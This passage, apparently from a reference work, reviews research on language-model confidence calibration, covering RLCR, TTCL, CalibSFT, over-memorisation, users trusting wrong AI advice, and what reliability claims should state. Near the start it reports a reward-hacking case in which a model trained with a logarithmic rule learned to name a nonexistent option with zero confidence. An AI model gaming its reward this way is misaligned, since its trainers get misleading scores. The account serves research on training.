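A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. Ordinary training would give both wrong answers a reward of zero.

The squared term is the Brier score. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. That score is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

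The logarithmic scoring rule is also proper, but when it is combined with a reward for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and states 30%, its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, its reward is 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the paper that introduced RLCR, reports this behavior on a toy task in which the model had to predict the next of several numbered "arms". With the logarithmic rule, the model learned to name an arm that did not exist and state zero confidence, so its accuracy and calibration error were both 0. With the Brier term, it reached 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 2 points.

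MIT EECS's announcement, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, reports that RLCR cut a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error on real benchmarks by up to 90% with no loss of accuracy, including on six datasets not used in training. RLCR also did better than a separate classifier trained to score the answers afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, made calibration worse than in the base model. According to Puri, the models became more capable and more overconfident at the same time.

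### Does ordinary reinforcement learning make models overconfident?

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of model and reached a more favourable conclusion. Instruct models have learned to follow requests in general. Distilled models have also learned to imitate the long written solutions of a stronger reasoning model. For the third kind, developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the table, AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy is in percent and ECE is in points. The last column gives the number of questions each model declined to attempt on SimpleQA and a second factual test.

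| Model | Kind | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruct | 9.7 | 75.2 | 5.3 | 62.3 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 65.7 | 24.0 | 7.3 | 70.2 | 76 |
| Skywork-32B | Reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 62.4 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruct | 23.0 | 57.0 | 21.4 | 51.5 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 68.0 | 13.6 | 29.7 | 32.4 | 81 |

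Calibration on AIME improved greatly with reasoning training. Much of the improvement fits the hard-easy effect, because accuracy rose too. But higher accuracy can't explain why Skywork had a lower calibration error than the distilled model its developers started from (in the row above), because Skywork was less accurate.

On factual questions, by contrast, the distilled model was worse calibrated than the instruct model, and reinforcement learning only brought it back to about the instruct model's level. The reasoning models also declined far fewer questions. Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain this for the smaller reasoning models, which were generally little more accurate than the instruct models on questions that both attempted. DeepSeek-R1 did improve on its instruct counterpart, V3, which suggests that the problem is worse in small models, although R1 is not a direct continuation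 of V3.

The two studies may disagree largely because they started from different kinds of models. The MIT team compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a base model, and the GPT-4 plots suggest that base models can be well calibrated before further training. Zeng and colleagues started from instruct and distilled models that were already badly overconfident, so these models had more room to improve.

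In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correctness alone. On mathematics benchmarks, its calibration error fell from 34.4 to 31.5 points and its accuracy rose by 5 points. On general benchmarks, which were mostly factual questions, its calibration error rose from 46.9 to 51.5 points and its accuracy fell slightly. If nearly all of this error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence rose by 2 or 3 points on both sets. The training seems to have made the model slightly more confident on both but more accurate only on mathematics.

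### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Even if training improves calibration on familiar kinds of question, users also need it to work on others. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, studied what such training teaches. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered directly, without written reasoning. For each question, the team computed two quantities from the probabilities a model gave to the options:

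- Its accuracy on the question is the probability it gave to the correct option.
- Its output consistency is how concentrated those probabilities are, whichever option they favour.

Before training, the team prompted each model to estimate its accuracy on a question it had not yet answered. The estimates were almost unrelated to true accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. The team then trained each model together with a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into one number. The training reduced the squared difference between that number and the true accuracy. On test questions from topics left out of the training, the probe's number had a correlation of 0.73 with true accuracy.

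The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the first figure comes from a verbal estimate and the second from a probe. An untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, so the team had no exact baseline.

In most of the models, trained confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency when the test topics were close to the training topics, but followed consistency more closely when the topics were more distinct. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, was trained on easy addition, easy subtraction and harder multiplication, then tested on easy multiplication. Its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were more distinct, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

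The difference matters most when a model reliably picks a wrong option. The earlier model that chose the same wrong option in 97% of runs had a consistency of 0.88, and confidence that follows consistency will be high for such a question. Qwen3.5-9B greatly overestimated its accuracy on many medical questions of this kind. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, although its true accuracy was often lower.

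Yax and colleagues then tested every trained model on all the datasets. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on the academic and medical questions. For models trained on the academic or medical questions, confidence tracked consistency on all the datasets. They also measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The further a question was from the training questions, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency rather than its accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between questions.

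One proposed explanation is that a model can learn two things from such training. It can learn to judge how consistently it would give the same answer, which works for any question, and it can learn from examples which topics it tends to get right, which helps only on similar topics. The first ability also appeared earlier in training. But a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so it may be unable to detect errors it makes consistently.

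The training is still useful on distant questions. In medicine, the correlation between confidence and accuracy is still high, at 0.81, because the answers a competent model gives consistently are usually right. On a new task, this kind of confidence should fall if the model's answers vary, but stay high if the model misapplies the same familiar rule every time.

The study tested only recall, and only in small models whose weights the team had compressed to save memory. Models that reason before answering may gain other evidence about their errors. "Distance" here means distance from the questions used to train confidence. A question about ophthalmology may be far from those questions even if its answer appeared many times in pre-training, so the experiment does not directly test novelty in the sense used elsewhere in this reference.

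### From mathematics to trivia

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, tested how well RLCR carries over to another subject. They used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then gave the model other mathematics tests and trivia questions. In the table, AMC is another mathematics competition, and NQ and TriviaQA are sets of factual questions.

| Test | Accuracy after training (%) | ECE before (points) | ECE after (points) |
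|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 80.6 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 27.5 | 83.9 | 15.7 |
| TriviaQA | 25.7 | 73.5 | 59.9 |
| NQ | 12.6 | 87.3 | 73.0 |

RLCR helped on all four tests, which is consistent with MIT's claim about unseen datasets, but a model with an error of 73 points is still severely overconfident. Zhang and colleagues point out the contrast between AMC and NQ. Difficulty could partly explain it, since the model got most AMC problems right and most NQ questions wrong.

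The two middle rows are more informative because the trained model was about equally accurate on AIME 2026 and TriviaQA, but its calibration error was nearly four times as large on TriviaQA. Low accuracy therefore can't be the main reason for the larger error. Neither can the age of the questions, since the AIME 2026 problems are newer than the model and TriviaQA dates from 2017. The AIME problems were on the same subject as the training. A model can also notice a contradiction while it works through an AIME calculation, but it may have nothing to check a remembered name against on TriviaQA.

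Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that calibration transfers well from factual questions to mathematics, although they write that it transfers poorly in this direction too. After they trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on factual questions, its calibration error was 10.3 points on AMC and 33.4 on AIME 2026, compared with 13.1 and 34.8 after training on mathematics. Training on facts thus improved calibration in mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, although the model was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Calibration may have improved because the model gets most factual questions wrong, so training on them gives it more practice at stating low confidence.

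### CalibSFT and test-time calibration

Wang and colleagues tried to fix models' lack of practice with low confidence values. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the confidence values it states. If it states 95% in 99 answers out of 100, it seldom receives the better reward that 30% would have earned, so it has little chance to learn from it. RLCR's best possible policy may be well calibrated, but a model that starts out this way has trouble reaching it.

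CalibSFT adds a training stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model is right in 20 of the 50 attempts, its success rate is 40%, so the target is 70% for each right answer and 20% for each wrong one. These targets still average 40% across the 50 attempts. The researchers then select answers so that all target values are equally common, and train the model to state these values. The model learns to imitate reasoning only from correct answers, so it can learn low confidence from wrong ones without copying their mistakes.

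With CalibSFT before RLCR, Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general benchmarks, while accuracy rose slightly on both. All of the training used mathematics, so the improvement on general benchmarks shows that the effect carried over to other subjects. But CalibSFT without reinforcement learning taught the model to state lower confidence on the general benchmarks without helping it identify its errors, and discrimination there fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

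Zhang and colleagues retrain the model on the new task without giving it the correct answers. Their method, test-time calibration learning (TTCL), has the model answer each new question 32 times. The most frequent answer counts as correct, and each answer's target confidence is the share of attempts that gave it. An answer given in 24 attempts, for example, has a target of 75%. The model could learn to give the same answer every time and claim certainty, so TTCL bases the targets mostly on earlier attempts and changes them slowly.

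Applied to the model trained on mathematics, TTCL reduced the calibration error on NQ from 73 to 29 points and raised discrimination from 0.66 to 0.86, a large gain for a method that trains without the right answers. But its target is a form of output consistency, so if all 32 attempts give the same wrong answer, the method trains the model to give that answer full confidence. Zhang and colleagues prove that their training objective stays close to the ideal one, within a limit set by the average gap between an answer's share of the attempts and its true chance of being right. For a consistent error, that gap is as large as it can be. The method also requires a batch of questions and a training run, so it would be little help to someone with one unusual question.

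### Memorised solutions

Overconfidence can also grow while accuracy on the usual test barely changes. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a large set of worked mathematics problems and compared it after 3 and 10 passes through the data. On GSM8K, a test similar to the training problems, accuracy was 75.6% after 3 passes and 76.4% after 10. But the perplexity of the test solutions rose several-fold. Perplexity is high when a model gives low probability to the words of a text, so after 10 passes the model gave very low probability to valid solutions that differed from those it had memorised.

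Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorisation and report that it harms calibration. It also made the model slightly worse on less familiar material, with average accuracy on six other tests at 58.1% after 10 passes, compared with 60.2% after 3. Nearly half of that drop came from a multiple-choice science test on which both versions scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the drop may reflect trouble with the answer format. Adding a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" to the GSM8K questions lowered accuracy by an average of 4 points for the longer-trained model and 1.5 points for the other.

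These effects are modest and come from one small model, but a common practice makes them easy to miss. Developers often save several versions of a model during training and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. When Ruan and colleagues did this, they selected the version after 9 passes, which scored 67.9% on the less familiar tests, compared with 71.3% for the version after a single pass.

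## What confident errors mean for claims of reliability

Choosing a model by its accuracy on one set of problems can mean choosing a version that does worse on less familiar ones, as Ruan and colleagues found. People who take a model's published accuracy as a promise about their own work risk a similar mistake. The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. An accuracy figure holds for a particular mix of tasks.
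2. Users often cannot tell which of their own tasks are new to the model.
3. The model's confidence does not mark those tasks for them.

If all three are true, a figure measured mostly on familiar tasks does not transfer to new work.

### One model, two mixes of tasks

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 95% of familiar tasks right and 50% of novel ones. If a share s of the tasks is novel, its overall accuracy is

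0.95(1 − s) + 0.50s = 0.95 − 0.45s

The table shows what this means for 1,000 tasks.

| Novel tasks | Overall accuracy | Errors on familiar tasks | Errors on novel tasks | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| 500 | 72.5% | 25 | 250 | 275 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0 | 500 | 500 |

A developer whose test contains 10% novel tasks can truthfully report 90.5% accuracy, but a researcher whose work is half novel will get 72.5% from the same model. Even when a user's mix of tasks matches the test, the average doesn't show that the novel tenth of the work produces more than half of the errors.

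Accuracy on new tasks is rising, and the ARC-AGI-3 and First Proof results show how quickly it can rise, but total errors could still increase because people may give a better model more unfamiliar work. If the model's accuracy on novel tasks went from 50% to 80%, the 95 errors in the second row would fall to 65. But if half the work were novel instead of a tenth, the improved model would make 125 errors, more than the weaker model made. If accuracy on novel tasks reached 95%, the mix would no longer matter and the argument would fail.

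Higher accuracy also does not guarantee more predictable behavior. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released over about two years. They scored how consistent the agents were between runs, how well they coped with small changes such as reworded instructions, and how well their confidence predicted success. The combined score improved only slightly while accuracy rose. The small gain is striking because the total includes the Brier score, which automatically improves for an overconfident agent when its accuracy rises. However, the study appeared in February 2026, before GPT-6 Astra.

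### Can users recognise a new task?

The second premise is weaker for experts, who often know when a question is new. A mathematician may know that nobody has published a certain lemma, and a tax lawyer may know that a rule changed last month. For such questions, they can ignore the general accuracy figure and check the model's answers carefully.

But experts know what is new to their field, which may differ from what is new to the model. Erdős Problem 397 was on a list of open problems although its solution had been online for years. Many readers in the region would already know the answers to Kale's Marathi questions about local politics, but some of those answers may have been missing from the models' training data. Experts also ask questions outside their own field, where they don't have the same knowledge of what is new.

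Knowing a lot about AI may not help either. In a study described by WBUR (2026), people with more technical knowledge of AI tended to be more confident about their own performance but worse at judging it. That result concerns knowledge of AI, so it does not show that subject experts fail to notice unfamiliar questions.

### How much checking useful confidence would save

Suppose that checking an answer takes 8 minutes and catches any error, while an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 8%.

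Suppose the model gives 95% confidence to its answers on the 900 familiar tasks and 50% to its answers on the 100 novel ones. The user accepts the familiar answers, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and checks the novel ones. The checking takes 800 minutes, and the 45 errors among the accepted answers add 4,500 minutes, for a total of 5,300.

If the model gives every answer the same confidence and the user can't identify the novel tasks, each answer has a 9.5% chance of being wrong as far as the user can tell. That is above the 8% threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the user has to check all 1,000 answers, which takes 8,000 minutes. If each check took 10 minutes, checking would not be worthwhile for any answer, and the user would accept all 95 errors. Without a useful signal, the user has to check everything or nothing. Checking a random sample would show the overall error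 rate, but not which of the unchecked answers are wrong.

Overconfidence alone does not remove this benefit. If the model gave the novel answers 80% confidence, it would be overconfident by 30 points, but the user would still know which 100 answers to check. The third premise therefore has to be about discrimination rather than calibration.

Some models' errors rarely come with low confidence scores, even on standard questions. *Performance of the Large Language Models* reports on a test of 237 questions from the Chinese nursing licensing exam. GPT-4o gave 71 wrong answers, 67 of them with a confidence score of 8 or higher. Only five of all its answers scored lower, so checking those would have caught four errors and missed the other 67.

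A model's token probabilities may indicate whether its answer is right better than its stated confidence does, but users may not see them. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model tested stated confidence above 80% whether its answer was right or wrong. The probabilities the models gave to the answer tokens were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right. When it was wrong, the probability was often spread over several options. Developers could show users these probabilities, although confidence may follow consistency more than accuracy on unfamiliar topics, as Yax and colleagues found.

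### What people do with wrong answers

Even without a signal from the model, users could protect themselves by admitting that they don't know enough to judge an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit this when AI advice is available. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered, or declined to answer, six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*.

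The team asked about details that online text seldom mentions, so many of the answers were probably missing from the models' training data. Step 3.5 Flash, the AI system in the experiments, got almost all of the questions wrong. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. The live system sometimes failed to respond, so the team repeated the experiment with stored answers. This time, participants declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

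The other three experiments also recorded accuracy. When participants were not paid for accuracy, they answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with access to it. In one experiment, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

The participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. In Study 3, participants without AI or payment were right on 28% of the questions, declined 32%, and were wrong on 40%. With AI, participants were right on 11%, declined 2%, and were wrong on 87%.

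Small payments helped somewhat. In Study 3, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder at every question. Among those with AI, this raised accuracy from 11% to 16% and abstention from 2% to 8%, and they asked for advice less often. But participants without AI abstained on 41% of the questions under the same payment rule. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and abstention without payment still fell from 35% to 1%.

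Participants in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues did not know that the team had chosen questions the model would fail. The team argues that following advice that was usually wrong can't have been sensible delegation, but people whose chatbots usually give them good answers have some reason to trust the next one. The experiments may show what happens when people extend that trust to different kinds of questions. Extending it that way would be the same mistake as applying a general accuracy figure to new work.

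The results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the film questions correctly, except the hardest one. The team also didn't test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. Birchtree's blog post *Validate those AI answers, people* rightly objects that the experiments did not compare AI advice with wrong text written by people, so the participants might have trusted any fluent answer. The paper had not yet passed peer review when IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* covered it.

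### People are overconfident too

People also judge their own performance badly, which critics of AI overconfidence sometimes forget. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on five tasks, including two that are close to the new tasks discussed here.

One set had 22 trivia questions that required combining facts from one or more web pages. For example, participants had to say whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 major league season. The other set had 30 questions based on unpublished data from a university, such as which sports team had the higher average grade. Every question had two options, so guessing would give an average of 11 right answers on the first set and 15 on the second. The people and the chatbots estimated their scores before and after each set.

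| | Right out of 22 (combining facts) | Estimate before | Estimate after | Right out of 30 (unpublished data) | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemini Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
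| Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's announcement for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that only the human participants seemed able to adjust their estimates after the task. The results in the paper it announces are more mixed. Both Claude models improved their estimates after the trivia questions, while people's estimates fell below what guessing would give. Across all five tasks, the chatbots were better calibrated than people in 13 of 24 comparisons and worse in 7.

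The worst result came from a sketch-recognition game. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted it would get about 10 of 20 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated its score at 14.4. All the chatbots in the study date from early 2025 or before, so these results may not describe current systems.

Confidence in individual answers was of little use for identifying errors by either people or chatbots. On the trivia questions, the discrimination score was 0.50 for people, no better than chance, and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet, the highest-scoring chatbot. On the unpublished data, all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.58.

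People are often no better calibrated than models, so the objection is right about that. But this doesn't justify inferring reliability on new work from reliability on familiar work, because a person's record on routine cases is also poor evidence about unusual ones. This is partly why hospitals use second opinions and journals use referees.

Oppenheimer notes in Carnegie Mellon's announcement that a person's frown or slow reply can reveal doubt, while a chatbot offers fewer such cues. People's confidence can also indicate accuracy on some tasks. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge news headlines. Confidence in a specific judgement predicted greater accuracy, but confidence in one's general abilities predicted lower accuracy.

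### Tests and formal proofs

A user who can easily check an answer may not need the model's confidence. Birchtree describes language models as a powerful tool for programming because mistakes show up as soon as the software doesn't do what it should.

This is true of errors that stop a program or produce visibly wrong output, but others can go unnoticed for years. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but gives the wrong answer for 2100. Tests can replace confidence only for the cases they cover, so somebody has to think of the unusual ones.

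Having the same model write the tests may not help, because it could overlook the same case again. If two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same errors, they still miss 10%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often they all fail.

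Formal proof provides a stronger check. When Lean accepts a proof, the model's confidence no longer matters, provided the formal statement expresses what the user meant, which it may not. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Someone might ask a model to prove that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n, including 0. In Lean, this is false when n is 0, because the left side equals 1. A model could disprove the statement, and the disproof would be valid but irrelevant to ordinary arithmetic.

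A person therefore still has to check the statement and its definitions. This is usually much less work than checking a long proof, so formal proof greatly reduces the need for confidence in mathematics. But a formal proof isn't always available, and about half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were unverified at release.

Most other work has only partial checks. Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained references to nonexistent works and an invented court quotation, apparently produced by AI. Looking up each reference would have exposed these errors quickly. Catching a real reference that doesn't support the claim takes longer, because someone has to read it. For a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion, the only adequate check may be another expert's judgement, which is expensive enough that it matters whether the model's confidence is a useful guide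 to its accuracy.

### Conclusions that do not follow

A model that has partly learned a procedure, or applies it unreliably, will make errors on new tasks, so such errors do not show that a model only recites memorized answers. GPT-4 got most base-9 sums wrong, but it got most of them right once its prompt contained enough worked examples.

Solving some open problems does not show that a model's next answer can be trusted. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 open problems, presents a confident proof for each, and is right about 20. Those 20 proofs may be important results, but the next proof has only about a 2% chance of being correct. The system would still be very useful to mathematicians if they had a quick, dependable way to check its proofs. Otherwise, they would have to read about 50 proofs to find each correct one.

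The argument also doesn't show that accuracy on new tasks is low. If a model gets 95% of familiar tasks right, its accuracy on new ones could be 50% or 94%, and only testing it on new tasks would show which.

### What a reliability claim should specify

According to Pan and colleagues, a valid reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence. An invented example shows what such a claim might look like for a legal assistant:

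*With web search on and no human review, version 3.2 of the assistant answered 570 of 600 questions about tenancy law that was in force before its training cut-off, and 542 of those answers were right. It answered 150 of 200 questions about law that had changed since then, and 90 of those answers were right. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, 3% were wrong on the older law and 35% on the changed law. Two solicitors graded every answer without seeing the confidence scores.*

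The claim names the version and the tools because they can change the result, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra show. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes, because the old evidence may no longer apply. So a claim should also state when the tests took place and which changes would require new ones.

A claim of reliability should define failure precisely enough for two graders to agree. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, which makes sense for a proof but may be unnecessary for a translation. They also reasonably count a justified refusal to answer as a success, but a system that declined every question would then look very reliable, so the claim also has to give the abstention rate. The example gives this rate for both groups of questions.

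Reporting confidence separately for each group shows whether high confidence still predicts correct answers on new tasks. A single total, such as the RadLE 2.0 score, can't show this. In the example, a user can probably accept highly confident answers to low-stakes questions about the older law, but has to check all answers about the changed law.

For systems that act on a user's behalf, the claim should also state how much results vary between runs. Two agents can both have 90% accuracy if one has a 90% chance of succeeding at every task, while the other always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails at the rest. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. The second agent's failures are easier to plan for, once users know which tasks cause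 them. An agent that failed every time would also score 1, so that score doesn't mean an agent is usually right.

The number of tasks limits how strong a claim of reliability can be, even if the system made no errors. If a system gets all n independent tasks right, the usual 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. Ten correct proofs out of ten are therefore compatible with an error rate of more than 25%, while 60 out of 60 would put the limit at about 5%. The tasks also have to be representative of the ones the claim covers, because many successes on familiar questions would not lower the limit for new ones.

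With separate results for familiar and new questions, users can calculate the error rate for their own work. If a fifth of a housing adviser's questions concern law that has changed since the cut-off, the invented assistant would give about 10 wrong answers per 100 questions, 6 of them about the changed law.
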